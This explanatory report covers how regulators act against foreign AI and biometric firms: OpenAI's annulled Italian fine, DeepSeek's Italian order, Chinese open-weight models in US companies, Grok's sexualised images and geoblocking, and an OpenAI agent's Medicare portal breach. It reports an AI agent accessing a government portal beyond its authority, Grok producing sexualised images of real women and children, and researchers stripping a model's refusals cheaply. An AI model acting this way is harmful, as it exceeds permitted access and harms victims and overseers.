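The demands in Illinois were also smaller. The European authorities wanted Clearview to stop collecting their residents' faces and delete those it had, but its product depends on collecting faces. The ACLU obtained limits on Clearview's customers and an opt-out, and the company kept its government business. Hamilton thought Clearview was unlikely to settle on terms that gave up its business model. He also noted that BIPA could not support a nationwide order in the class action because only the Illinois residents had claims under it, so people elsewhere depend on their own legislatures. Clearview has extended its opt-out to other states, including California and Virginia, where new privacy laws required it, but not to New York, where it is headquartered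 and where the state senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026.

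## OpenAI and DeepSeek in Italy

Clearview never opened an office in the EU, so any national authority could fine it. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, also had no European office when it launched the chatbot in November 2022, but Ireland recognised its Dublin subsidiary before Italy's data protection authority had finished its case. The Italian authority still fined OpenAI €15 million, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine because the case belonged to the Irish authority. The Italian authority also acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no office in the EU, and in that case it did not have to defer to another authority. However, anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and an order against the company does not affect copies that other people run.

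### The one-stop-shop

Each national authority normally applies the GDPR on its own territory. For companies with an establishment in the EU, a system called the one-stop-shop covers processing that affects people in several member states. The authority of the country where the company has its main or only establishment becomes the lead authority. It investigates, shows a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and then adopts the binding decision. If the authorities cannot resolve an objection to the draft, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, decides it.

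A company with no establishment in the EU, such as Clearview, has no lead authority. Opening an office therefore gives a foreign developer one main regulator instead of several dozen. It also puts staff, bank accounts and a legal entity within reach of European officials. For most developers the benefit outweighs this exposure, and setting up a subsidiary is far easier than moving a whole company.

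### A month without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. After press reports, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an investigation on its own initiative (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

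The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and set conditions, including an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. Within those weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave users a way to keep their data out of training and added an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) attributes these changes to the ban rather than to any fine. That is plausible, because the ban cut OpenAI off from its Italian users at once, while a company can contest a fine for years.

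The Garante kept investigating and opened penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December, it found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 leak to it, which the GDPR requires within 72 hours. It also found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it began, had told people too little about how it used their data, and had no system for checking ages. In the Garante's view, OpenAI had also never run the information campaign. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

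OpenAI appealed on ten grounds to Rome's court of first instance. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). OpenAI did so that May. The Garante had never collected the €20 million it demanded from Clearview, but this time the guarantee meant it would have been paid if it had won.

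### Why the fine fell

On 18 March 2026 a single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante was no longer competent to make it. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The outcome depended on a few dates. OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante had opened the penalty proceedings. The judge accepted that the Garante was entitled to open the proceedings. But the Garante issued its decision more than eight months after the recognition, and in her view it should have sent the file to the Irish commission by then.

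The GDPR has no rule for what happens when a company acquires an establishment halfway through a case. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which she treated as authoritative guidance although it is not binding law. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision.

The Garante had tried to divide the case by sending Ireland the continuing violations and keeping those it considered finished, such as the failure to report the leak. It relied on a sentence in the opinion which said that the questions concerned "mainly" continuing violations. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also reasoned that competence cannot depend on whether a violation has ended, because a court must settle who is competent before it examines the violations. She added that dividing a case would create the overlaps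 that the one-stop-shop exists to prevent, and noted that other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

Her rule is easy to apply because it requires only the dates of the recognition and the final decision. But it may leave nobody able to punish violations that had already ended. Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that Ireland's power as lead authority comes from the establishment, so it may not cover conduct that ended before the establishment existed. The deadline for reporting the leak passed on 23 March 2023, a day before OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary. If they are right, Ireland could not take over the case against these violations when Italy was removed from it.

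In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm disagrees. It says the file was merely transferred and expects Ireland to take up the violations. The wording of the EDPB opinion supports the firm's view, because it provides that the transferred proceeding will continue before the new lead authority, which could hardly happen if that authority had no power over the conduct in question. Ireland presumably also had ChatGPT users in 2022 and 2023, so its authority had some connection to the launch. But neither point shows that Ireland can punish a finished violation against Italians, and no court has decided the question. Christakis and Monga would like the EU's Court of Justice to do so.

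The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal it to Italy's supreme court. It suggests that foreign developers could launch without an office, accept any emergency orders, and then open a subsidiary in a convenient country before anyone issues a fine. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls this a playbook. Registering a company is not enough, however, because an establishment under EU data protection law needs real activity through stable arrangements. In OpenAI's case, nearly eleven months passed between registration and recognition. A regulator that wants to keep its case can try to decide it before the subsidiary is recognized as an establishment.

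### Is Ireland a lenient choice?

Meta, Google, Apple, LinkedIn and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish commission is the lead authority for a large share of the internet. Critics say companies prefer Ireland because it enforces the law gently. Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on big companies, according to noyb. When the commission proposed a decision against WhatsApp, eleven other authorities objected and the EDPB made it raise the fine substantially. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the commission over its refusal to investigate part of a May 2018 complaint about Meta. That September, Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as one of the three commissioners. Germany, France, Spain and Italy have formally raised concerns about the commission's record, PPC Land reports.

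The 0.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because billions of euros in Irish fines are still under appeal, including Meta's €1.2 billion penalty for sending data to the United States, the largest GDPR fine so far. In Luxembourg, a court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon in the same month as the Rome ruling. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. By one count that PPC Land cites, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that European authorities have announced since 2018 has been annulled or is being contested.

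The motive is also hard to establish. PPC Land itself attributes the big companies' choice of Ireland to the country's corporate tax regime, with oversight by the Irish regulator following automatically. OpenAI formed its subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, so it can't have been reacting to the ban. The recognition came soon after the Garante opened penalty proceedings, but the timing alone does not show that OpenAI was trying to escape them. Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary attributes the decision by OpenAI and other developers to open European offices partly to pressure from several national investigations. If so, the Garante lost the case because of an establishment it had helped bring about.

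Ireland's Data Protection Commission has used its powers on AI, though mostly without fines. In June 2024, after discussions with the commission, Meta paused its plan to train language models on public posts by adults in Europe. It resumed in May 2025 after improving its notices, making it easier to object and adding technical safeguards such as removing identifying details. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. Both interventions protected users throughout the EU, which an Italian order could not have done.

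The critics have a better case on the launch of ChatGPT. Ireland became the lead authority in February 2024, and other regulators sent it their files. By March 2026, neither Ireland nor any other authority except Italy's had published a final decision about the launch. Even a regulator that makes strict decisions can be lenient by taking years to reach them.

While they wait, the GDPR lets other authorities handle a case themselves if it concerns only an establishment in their country or substantially affects only people there. They can also act if the lead authority declines the case, and they can adopt urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months at a time. The Rome judge found that none of these exceptions applied to the OpenAI fine. Even with an Irish establishment in place, the Garante could probably repeat something like its 2023 ban, at least briefly, but it could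 not then issue its own fine. The EU AI Act avoids this dispute for the largest models by giving their supervision mainly to the European Commission.

### Two days from question to order

In January 2025, millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days. According to Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025), on 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

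The Garante rejected this on 30 January. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), relies on the rule that the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Officials confirmed that the app had disappeared from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked in Italy. Existing users could log in normally, although DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on large-scale attacks on its systems.

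DeepSeek's argument had some basis. Under the GDPR's preamble, the fact that people in the EU can open a website does not by itself prove that the company means to serve them, and DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English. But the company had offered its app in Italian stores until that week and was still serving the Italians who had signed up, so the Garante had good reason to conclude that it was offering them a service.

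The Garante found that DeepSeek had not properly answered its questions, explained its legal basis for each use of data, or appointed a representative in the EU, which the law requires of most foreign companies in its position. It also treated storing data in China as a breach of security rules. It ordered both companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, warned of criminal penalties and fines if they disobeyed, and opened a full investigation.

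| | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment in the EU | Irish subsidiary, recognised in February 2024 | None |
| Lead authority | Ireland, since that recognition | None; about a dozen authorities investigating separately by June 2026 |
| Response to Italy | Changed its product, returned, later contested the fine | Withdrew its app and denied that the GDPR applied |
| Italian measures | Ban lifted after a month; fine annulled | Order still in force in March 2026 |

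Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from Italy. This is more certain for the app than for the website, which still worked when the Garante issued its order. The order was addressed only to DeepSeek and did not require Italian internet providers to block access, so its effect on the website depended on whether DeepSeek complied.

DeepSeek could still follow OpenAI's example. Christakis and Monga point out that if it opened a genuine European subsidiary and had it recognised just before one of the authorities issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would defeat that fine and every other one still pending. DeepSeek would then deal mainly with one regulator, but that regulator could reach its assets and staff in Europe. DeepSeek says it has no plans to enter the Italian market, so it may not think this worthwhile.

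### Copies outside the developer's control

DeepSeek's best-known models are open-weight, meaning that anyone with suitable computers can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the models without DeepSeek's servers. When a company runs its own copy, DeepSeek does not see the users' questions and cannot switch the copy off.

The Italian order covers two named companies and the service they run. If a business in Milan runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers, DeepSeek is not processing the data of that business's customers, so it has no processing there to stop. Ordering DeepSeek to withdraw the weights would not end such use either, because people who already have the files can keep using them and pass them on.

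Running a copy of the model locally would remove some of the Garante's objections, because the data need not go to China and the business can publish a privacy notice in Italian. It would not remove risks that may come from how DeepSeek trained the model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) mentions research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure computer code when the request referred to politically sensitive topics.

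The United States faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report, by the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, followed a seven-month examination of Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

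Bot Mutiny, a small news site, relays details of how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on infrastructure in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A government that wanted to stop this use by acting against the developer would therefore have no payments to freeze or contract to forbid.

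Requiring developers to build in safeguards also offers weak protection. According to the same account, researchers spent about $4,400 to cut the rate at which the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, refused harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Even if a regulator persuaded Zhipu to make its model refuse such requests everywhere, a user could undo the change at a similar cost.

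Developers keep some control over future models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and offered their models only through their own servers, foreign regulators could order them to stop serving local users, as Italy did, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

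### Hosts, businesses and public purchasers

A regulator can still act against whoever runs the model. Italy's supreme court held in 2023 that the Garante may impose penalties where an Italian company handled the data and decided for itself what to do with it. The Milan business fits that description. The Garante could order the business to stop using the model or to use it differently, regardless of DeepSeek's position on European law.

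The one-stop-shop can apply again when a company hosts a model on its computers and sells access to it. If an American cloud company with its European headquarters in Dublin offers DeepSeek's models to customers across the EU, the Irish data protection authority would lead on the host's own cross-border processing. If the host has no European establishment, each national authority can act against it but may struggle to collect a fine. Someone who runs a model on a laptop purely for private purposes falls outside the GDPR. Regulation of open-weight models therefore works best against large organisations that could lose money or business through enforcement, and these also tend to affect the most people.

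Procurement is a government's simplest tool, because it can refuse to buy a Chinese developer's products without having jurisdiction over the developer. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the bar on federal use would allow a narrow set of waivers. These recommendations do not have the force of law. Earlier, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models for good practical reasons, including price and less dependence on a few American suppliers. They called for safeguards tailored to sensitive and high-risk uses, along with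 better American alternatives.

The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker whose products Congress later spent $5 billion helping American networks replace. The comparison exaggerates how hard the models would be to remove. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of them almost immediately, and that one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. This is the company's own estimate, but replacing the network equipment took years.

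The models are harder to find than a radio on a mast, so the chairmen also want a standard for recording where models come from and an AI "bill of materials" listing a product's components. Without such records, a purchaser may not know that a ban applies. For example, Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

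## Grok's sexualised images and the authorities that responded

In January 2026 three Asian governments told local networks to block Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because users had been getting it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. This was more direct than Italy's order against DeepSeek, which DeepSeek itself had to carry out. The blocks began within three weeks of the first big wave of images, and all three governments had lifted them by 1 February. By the end of March about ten other authorities, from the city of Baltimore to the European Commission, had opened cases or made demands. The regulators that could impose the largest fines had still not decided their cases in the autumn.

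### What Grok produced

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the most detailed official account of the episode, describes three ways people could reach Grok's image generator. They could use the chatbot built into the social network X, tag the @Grok account in a public conversation on X and get the image in a reply there, or use the separate Grok website and app. Images from the @Grok account were public by default, while images made the other two ways stayed private unless the user shared a link.

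From about April 2025, the @Grok account could edit pictures. On 23–24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took the user to Grok's website. Users soon found innocuous-sounding words that got past the filters. X and xAI began investigating on 28 December.

Reuters journalists watched requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis. A 24-hour count on 5–6 January found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour, 84 times the output of the five leading deepfake websites combined. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 images from the last week of December. Over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 400 showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

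The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced the most quoted total. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, so the figure for children is based on roughly a hundred pictures. Press estimates for about the same period were lower, at 1.8 million. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the volume but noted that the companies did not deny that the images existed. X told him that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That number counts the complaints X accepted and is weak evidence of how many images Grok made. xAI said it could not reliably produce a similar count for the separate website and app.

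### Who responded, and with what power

All the dates in the table are in 2026.

| Started | Authority | Legal power | Result and latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Japan's Cabinet Office | Requests and non-binding advice; the AI Promotion Act has no penalties | X had not replied a week later |
| 10 January | Indonesia's communications ministry | Blocking through local networks | Access restored on 1 February |
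| 11 January | Malaysia's communications regulator | Blocking through local networks | Access restored on 23 January, after X announced more safeguards |
| 12 January | Ofcom, UK | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; can ask a court to order blocking | Open in October, narrowed to illegal content |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Investigation and lawsuits under state law | Investigation opened |
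| 15 January | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Investigation and recommendations | Violation found on 11 June; matter unresolved |
| 16 January | Philippine communications department | Blocking, under child pornography and cybercrime laws | Lifted on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools |
| 23 January | 35 US state attorneys general | A joint letter without legal force; each can sue separately | Letter called on xAI to stop the deepfakes |
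| 26 January | European Commission | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover; interim measures; binding commitments | Undecided in early December |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Criminal search and summonses | X's office searched; Musk missed a hearing on 20 April; investigation continued |
| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office, UK | Fines and orders under data protection law | Investigations into X and xAI opened |
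| February | Data Protection Commission, Ireland | Fines and orders under the GDPR | Inquiry opened |
| 25 March | City of Baltimore | Consumer protection lawsuit | Suit filed |

No finding appears to have followed yet from California or from the British and Irish data protection authorities.

The blocks were quick because they required no action from X or xAI. Local network operators usually cut off a service by making its web address fail or by dropping traffic to its servers. This method is crude because it blocks harmless uses, such as a student's homework question, along with the sexualised images.

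Blocking Grok's website would disable the "Edit Image" button, which sent users there, but not the @Grok account, whose replies appear inside X. Network operators generally cannot see which part of an encrypted website a person is visiting, so a government that wanted to block the account this way would have to block all of X, which is a much bigger political step. On 9 January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he had asked for all options to be on the table. Anna Paulina Luna, a member of the US House of Representatives, called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X.

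Ofcom can also get a service blocked, but only through a court, in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and where blocking is a proportionate way to prevent significant harm. Before it can fine X, it must gather evidence, issue provisional findings and consider X's reply. In October, Ofcom was still gathering evidence, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that users who had not proved they were adults could still see some pornography that X's age checks were meant to hide. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding. The fix is the only change to X that Ofcom has so far attributed to its investigation, and it had no direct connection with the reports about Grok's images that prompted the investigation.

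### What Brussels has to decide

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms, and the European Commission supervises the largest platforms under it. These platforms must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content. They must also send the Commission a special assessment before launching any feature that would critically change those risks. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists both duties as part of the case. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission may impose measures if X does not change significantly, or accept commitments that X offers.

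*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that none of the three annual risk reports X published under the DSA assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or a system related to it.

X and xAI have some basis for disagreeing. They are legally separate companies that have shared a parent since March 2025, and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that @Grok is in many ways "like any other user account on X". Unlike ordinary accounts, however, @Grok has a button on everyone else's photographs. If the Commission accepted the companies' description, any large platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by having a sister company run it.

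Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the US administration on the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join X's court challenge to an earlier DSA fine over transparency. The Commission therefore has reason to expect that the US government would also oppose a fine over Grok.

Irish authorities remained involved alongside the DSA case. X has its EU establishment in Ireland, so under the GDPR's one-stop-shop the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for X's handling of personal data. The Paypers reports that Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is helping the European Commission with the DSA case. Irish police looked for the people who had requested the images, and by early March they had 244 open investigations, about half of them concerning child sexual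 abuse material.

### Offices without powers, and powers without offices

A company's local office helps a government only if the law gives officials power to act against it. X has offices in Paris and Japan. French prosecutors, with officers from the EU police agency Europol, searched the Paris office in a criminal investigation that began with X's algorithms and later expanded to include the deepfakes. They also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation. Japanese officials called in X's subsidiary and gave it written questions, but they could not threaten a penalty if it failed to answer.

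Canada had firm legal grounds to act but weak powers. Its federal privacy law for businesses applies to foreign companies with a "real and substantial connection" to the country. The commissioner found such a connection without relying on X's Canadian subsidiary. X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and Grok about 1.3 million, and a Canadian court had already held that a website operator can have this connection without a physical presence in the country.

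X and xAI argued that users were responsible, because the person who types the request decides to use somebody's photograph. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built and hosted the tool, earned money from it and collected the photographs that users submitted. He also criticised xAI for assessing the risk of sexualised deepfakes as low, and X for not including the current image model in its privacy assessment until March 2026, months after the scandal.

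The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies behind Grok had broken the law and recommended that they suspend its image tool, Grok Imagine, until they could prove that their safeguards worked. They refused, but accepted his other four recommendations, including a yearly audit by an outside firm, and promised quarterly reports. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, issued the same day, Dufresne (2026) called for the power to impose fines and binding orders, which his office lacks.

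Like Clearview, xAI is an American company, so Baltimore and the private claimants who have sued it can collect any award in the United States. Even a city can therefore put more financial pressure on xAI than some national governments can, but only if it wins in court.

### "Where it's illegal"

In a statement quoted by DW, X's safety team announced two changes on 14 January. The first applied to all users and prevented the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The second was a geoblock that would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear "and similar attire" through the account or the built-in chatbot "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

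News reports disagreed about what X's announcement meant. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, wrote that the limit on editing applied only where such pictures are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the editing limit as worldwide and the limit on generating new images as local, which fits X's wording better. The announcement did not mention Grok's separate website and app. xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that it had applied the same protections to them on the day of the announcement.

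To apply a geoblock, a service looks up the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a database that matches ranges of addresses to places. It can check the result against other signs of location, such as the phone's position or the country of the payment card. It then applies the rule for that place. TechSpot reports that X said it would use the geoblock in Britain, among other places. Two days earlier, the British government had announced that it would bring a law against creating non-consensual intimate images with AI into force that week.

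Users usually get around a geoblock with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer in another country so that the service receives that computer's address instead of theirs. Services can refuse addresses that belong to known VPN companies, but the companies keep adding new ones. The databases that match addresses to locations are also less accurate for regions than for countries, which matters when a block applies only to a US state.

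X's restrictions on Grok also failed in a simpler way, because they did not cover every route into the product. The Washington Times (2026) found on the day after the announcement that free users could still change images with the edit button, although X had said that only paying subscribers would be able to create or edit images. An earlier restriction stopped free users from getting images in public replies but left editing available on X's desktop site and in its app, according to TechSpot. CBS News reported on 26 January that X and Grok still let people undress others without consent. Gaps like these would also make a location-based rule much less effective.

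X also made itself responsible for deciding where such images are illegal, and the differences between laws are hard to build into a filter. In the spring, Canadian members of parliament amended a criminal bill to cover AI-generated intimate images of people who are "nearly nude". They voted down a further amendment on sexualised or humiliating images, which would have covered transparent swimwear. To follow the bill exactly, a company's filter would have to distinguish "nearly nude" images from those that only the rejected amendment would have covered.

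The geoblock X described has a deeper weakness, because it depends on the user's location, not the victim's. Someone in a country without a suitable law could make an image of a woman in Leeds and post it on X, where her colleagues in Leeds would see it. X could add a second geoblock to hide the picture from British users, but it would first have to identify the picture, and copies circulating elsewhere might still harm her. The Law Society of Ireland's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026) reports that the head of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre called the restrictions "not enough".

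### One country or the whole world

Judges have disagreed for years about whether a court or regulator may demand more than a geoblock. The leading European decision is *Google v CNIL* (2019). People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links, such as those to outdated or irrelevant information, from the results for their name. Google removed these links from its European sites, like google.fr, but not from google.com. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, demanded removal everywhere. Google offered to hide the links from anyone searching from the country of the person concerned, whichever Google site they used. The CNIL thought users could evade this too easily and fined Google €100,000 in 2016.

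The EU's Court of Justice sided mostly with Google. It reasoned that many countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, and that countries balance privacy against access to information differently. EU law therefore required Google to remove the links only from its sites for all the member states. Google also had to prevent users in the EU from reaching the links through its other sites, or at least seriously discourage them. The court said that a national authority could still order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved under its own standards. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020.

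The Supreme Court of Canada had reached a different result in *Google v Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling Equustek's products as its own and using its trade secrets to make a competing device. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from the results on google.ca, but Datalink moved its material to new pages, and most of its customers were outside Canada. A judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

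The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority thought an order limited to Canada would be useless, because Datalink could still sell to everyone else. Google warned that obeying the order might break another country's law, and the majority replied that Google could return to court with evidence if that happened. The two dissenting judges objected that Google had done nothing wrong itself and that nobody had shown the order would work. Google then obtained a ruling in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. When it returned to court in British Columbia, the judge refused to change the order because Google, like Yahoo in France, could obey both countries' laws by removing the material.

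X has also disputed whether one country's regulator can order content removed worldwide. In 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, ordered it to remove videos of a bishop being stabbed in a Sydney church. X hid them from users in Australia, but the commissioner wanted them removed everywhere because Australians could still watch them using VPNs. A federal judge refused to extend a temporary order for worldwide removal, partly because other countries would probably ignore an Australian attempt to decide what their residents may watch.

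These decisions conflict less than they appear to, because they concerned different kinds of material. The Canadian case involved a seller's deception and stolen trade secrets, which most countries prohibit, and the judges stressed that the order did not obviously restrict free expression. The European and Australian cases involved information that other countries may lawfully want available. By that standard, the case for a worldwide order against Grok is strong for sexual images of children, which are illegal almost everywhere, and weaker for images of adults in bikinis.

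The case for worldwide rules is also stronger for image generators than for search engines. A search engine hides something that already exists, while a generator that refuses a request leaves no picture to copy or post across a border. But a global restriction also affects people who want lawful pictures of themselves or of consenting adults. The Canadian commissioner recommended suspending the image tool on all the companies' products and did not limit the request to Canada. He did not have to defend that scope in court, because he could only recommend it.

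### Did the blocks change Grok?

According to the Canadian commissioner's chronology, xAI first restricted the @Grok account on 8 January, two days before Indonesia blocked Grok, so the blocks cannot have forced those first restrictions. xAI stopped the account from responding to requests for sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image generation to paying subscribers. Governments had already started to apply pressure. French ministers had reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January, and Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January.

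The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks could have contributed to the broader changes of 14 January, but by then Ofcom had also opened an investigation, and California announced its own that same day. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each of these influenced the changes. xAI had reason to worry about California, where it is based, and about Britain, where Ofcom could seek a fine of a tenth of X's worldwide revenue. xAI lost users because of the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks but faced no fine from them.

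The Philippines offers better evidence that blocking works. Its government blocked Grok after the 14 January announcement, which had not satisfied it, and restored access five days later in return for a commitment to remove specific tools. Canada did not get commitments until June and could not get the companies to suspend anything. Blocking seems to help a government bargain quickly, although the Philippines lifted its block on the basis of a promise.

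AI Forensics found that people in minimal clothing appeared in over half of the images it sampled from late December, but in close to 10% of those it sampled on 13–14 January. The restrictions of 8 January, along with the bad publicity, are the most likely cause. Most of the fall came before the second round of restrictions could have had much effect, and excluding Indonesian and Malaysian users for a few days cannot explain it unless they had made an implausibly large share of the images. X told the Canadian commissioner in March that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but it did not say how many violations there had been before.

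On 11 June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women (Burgess, 2026). The same day, the Canadian commissioner declared his case unresolved because the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked. The three countries that had blocked Grok had all restored access more than four months earlier. Their blocks may have sped up the improvements, but they did not produce a lasting fix.

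The EU has since added a rule aimed at the missing safeguards. Its ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers systems made to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), so it could apply to a general-purpose product like Grok. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU on 3 December. One day is too short to judge the law, but the sites evidently did not close on their own. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce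 the DSA against X.

### The Medicare portal

National blocking is designed for harm that comes through local people using a foreign service. Australia faced a different kind of problem in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

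Blocking every OpenAI product for Australian residents would not have prevented this. A block stops people in Australia from sending requests to OpenAI, but an agent running on a server abroad sends its own requests to Australian websites. The operator of a portal can refuse connections from foreign addresses, but an agent with access to a computer in Australia can get round that too. Better passwords and access controls protect a portal wherever the visitor comes from.

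Australia's computer crime offences can apply to acts abroad that have results in Australia. But they generally require a person who knew that the access was unauthorised, and prosecutors would struggle to find one if the agent chose the step itself. Regulators could instead make developers responsible for what their agents do and require them to report incidents quickly. Governments learned about Grok within days because its images appeared in public, whereas Australia went about three months without knowing there was anything to investigate.

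## The EU AI Act and the spread of European rules abroad

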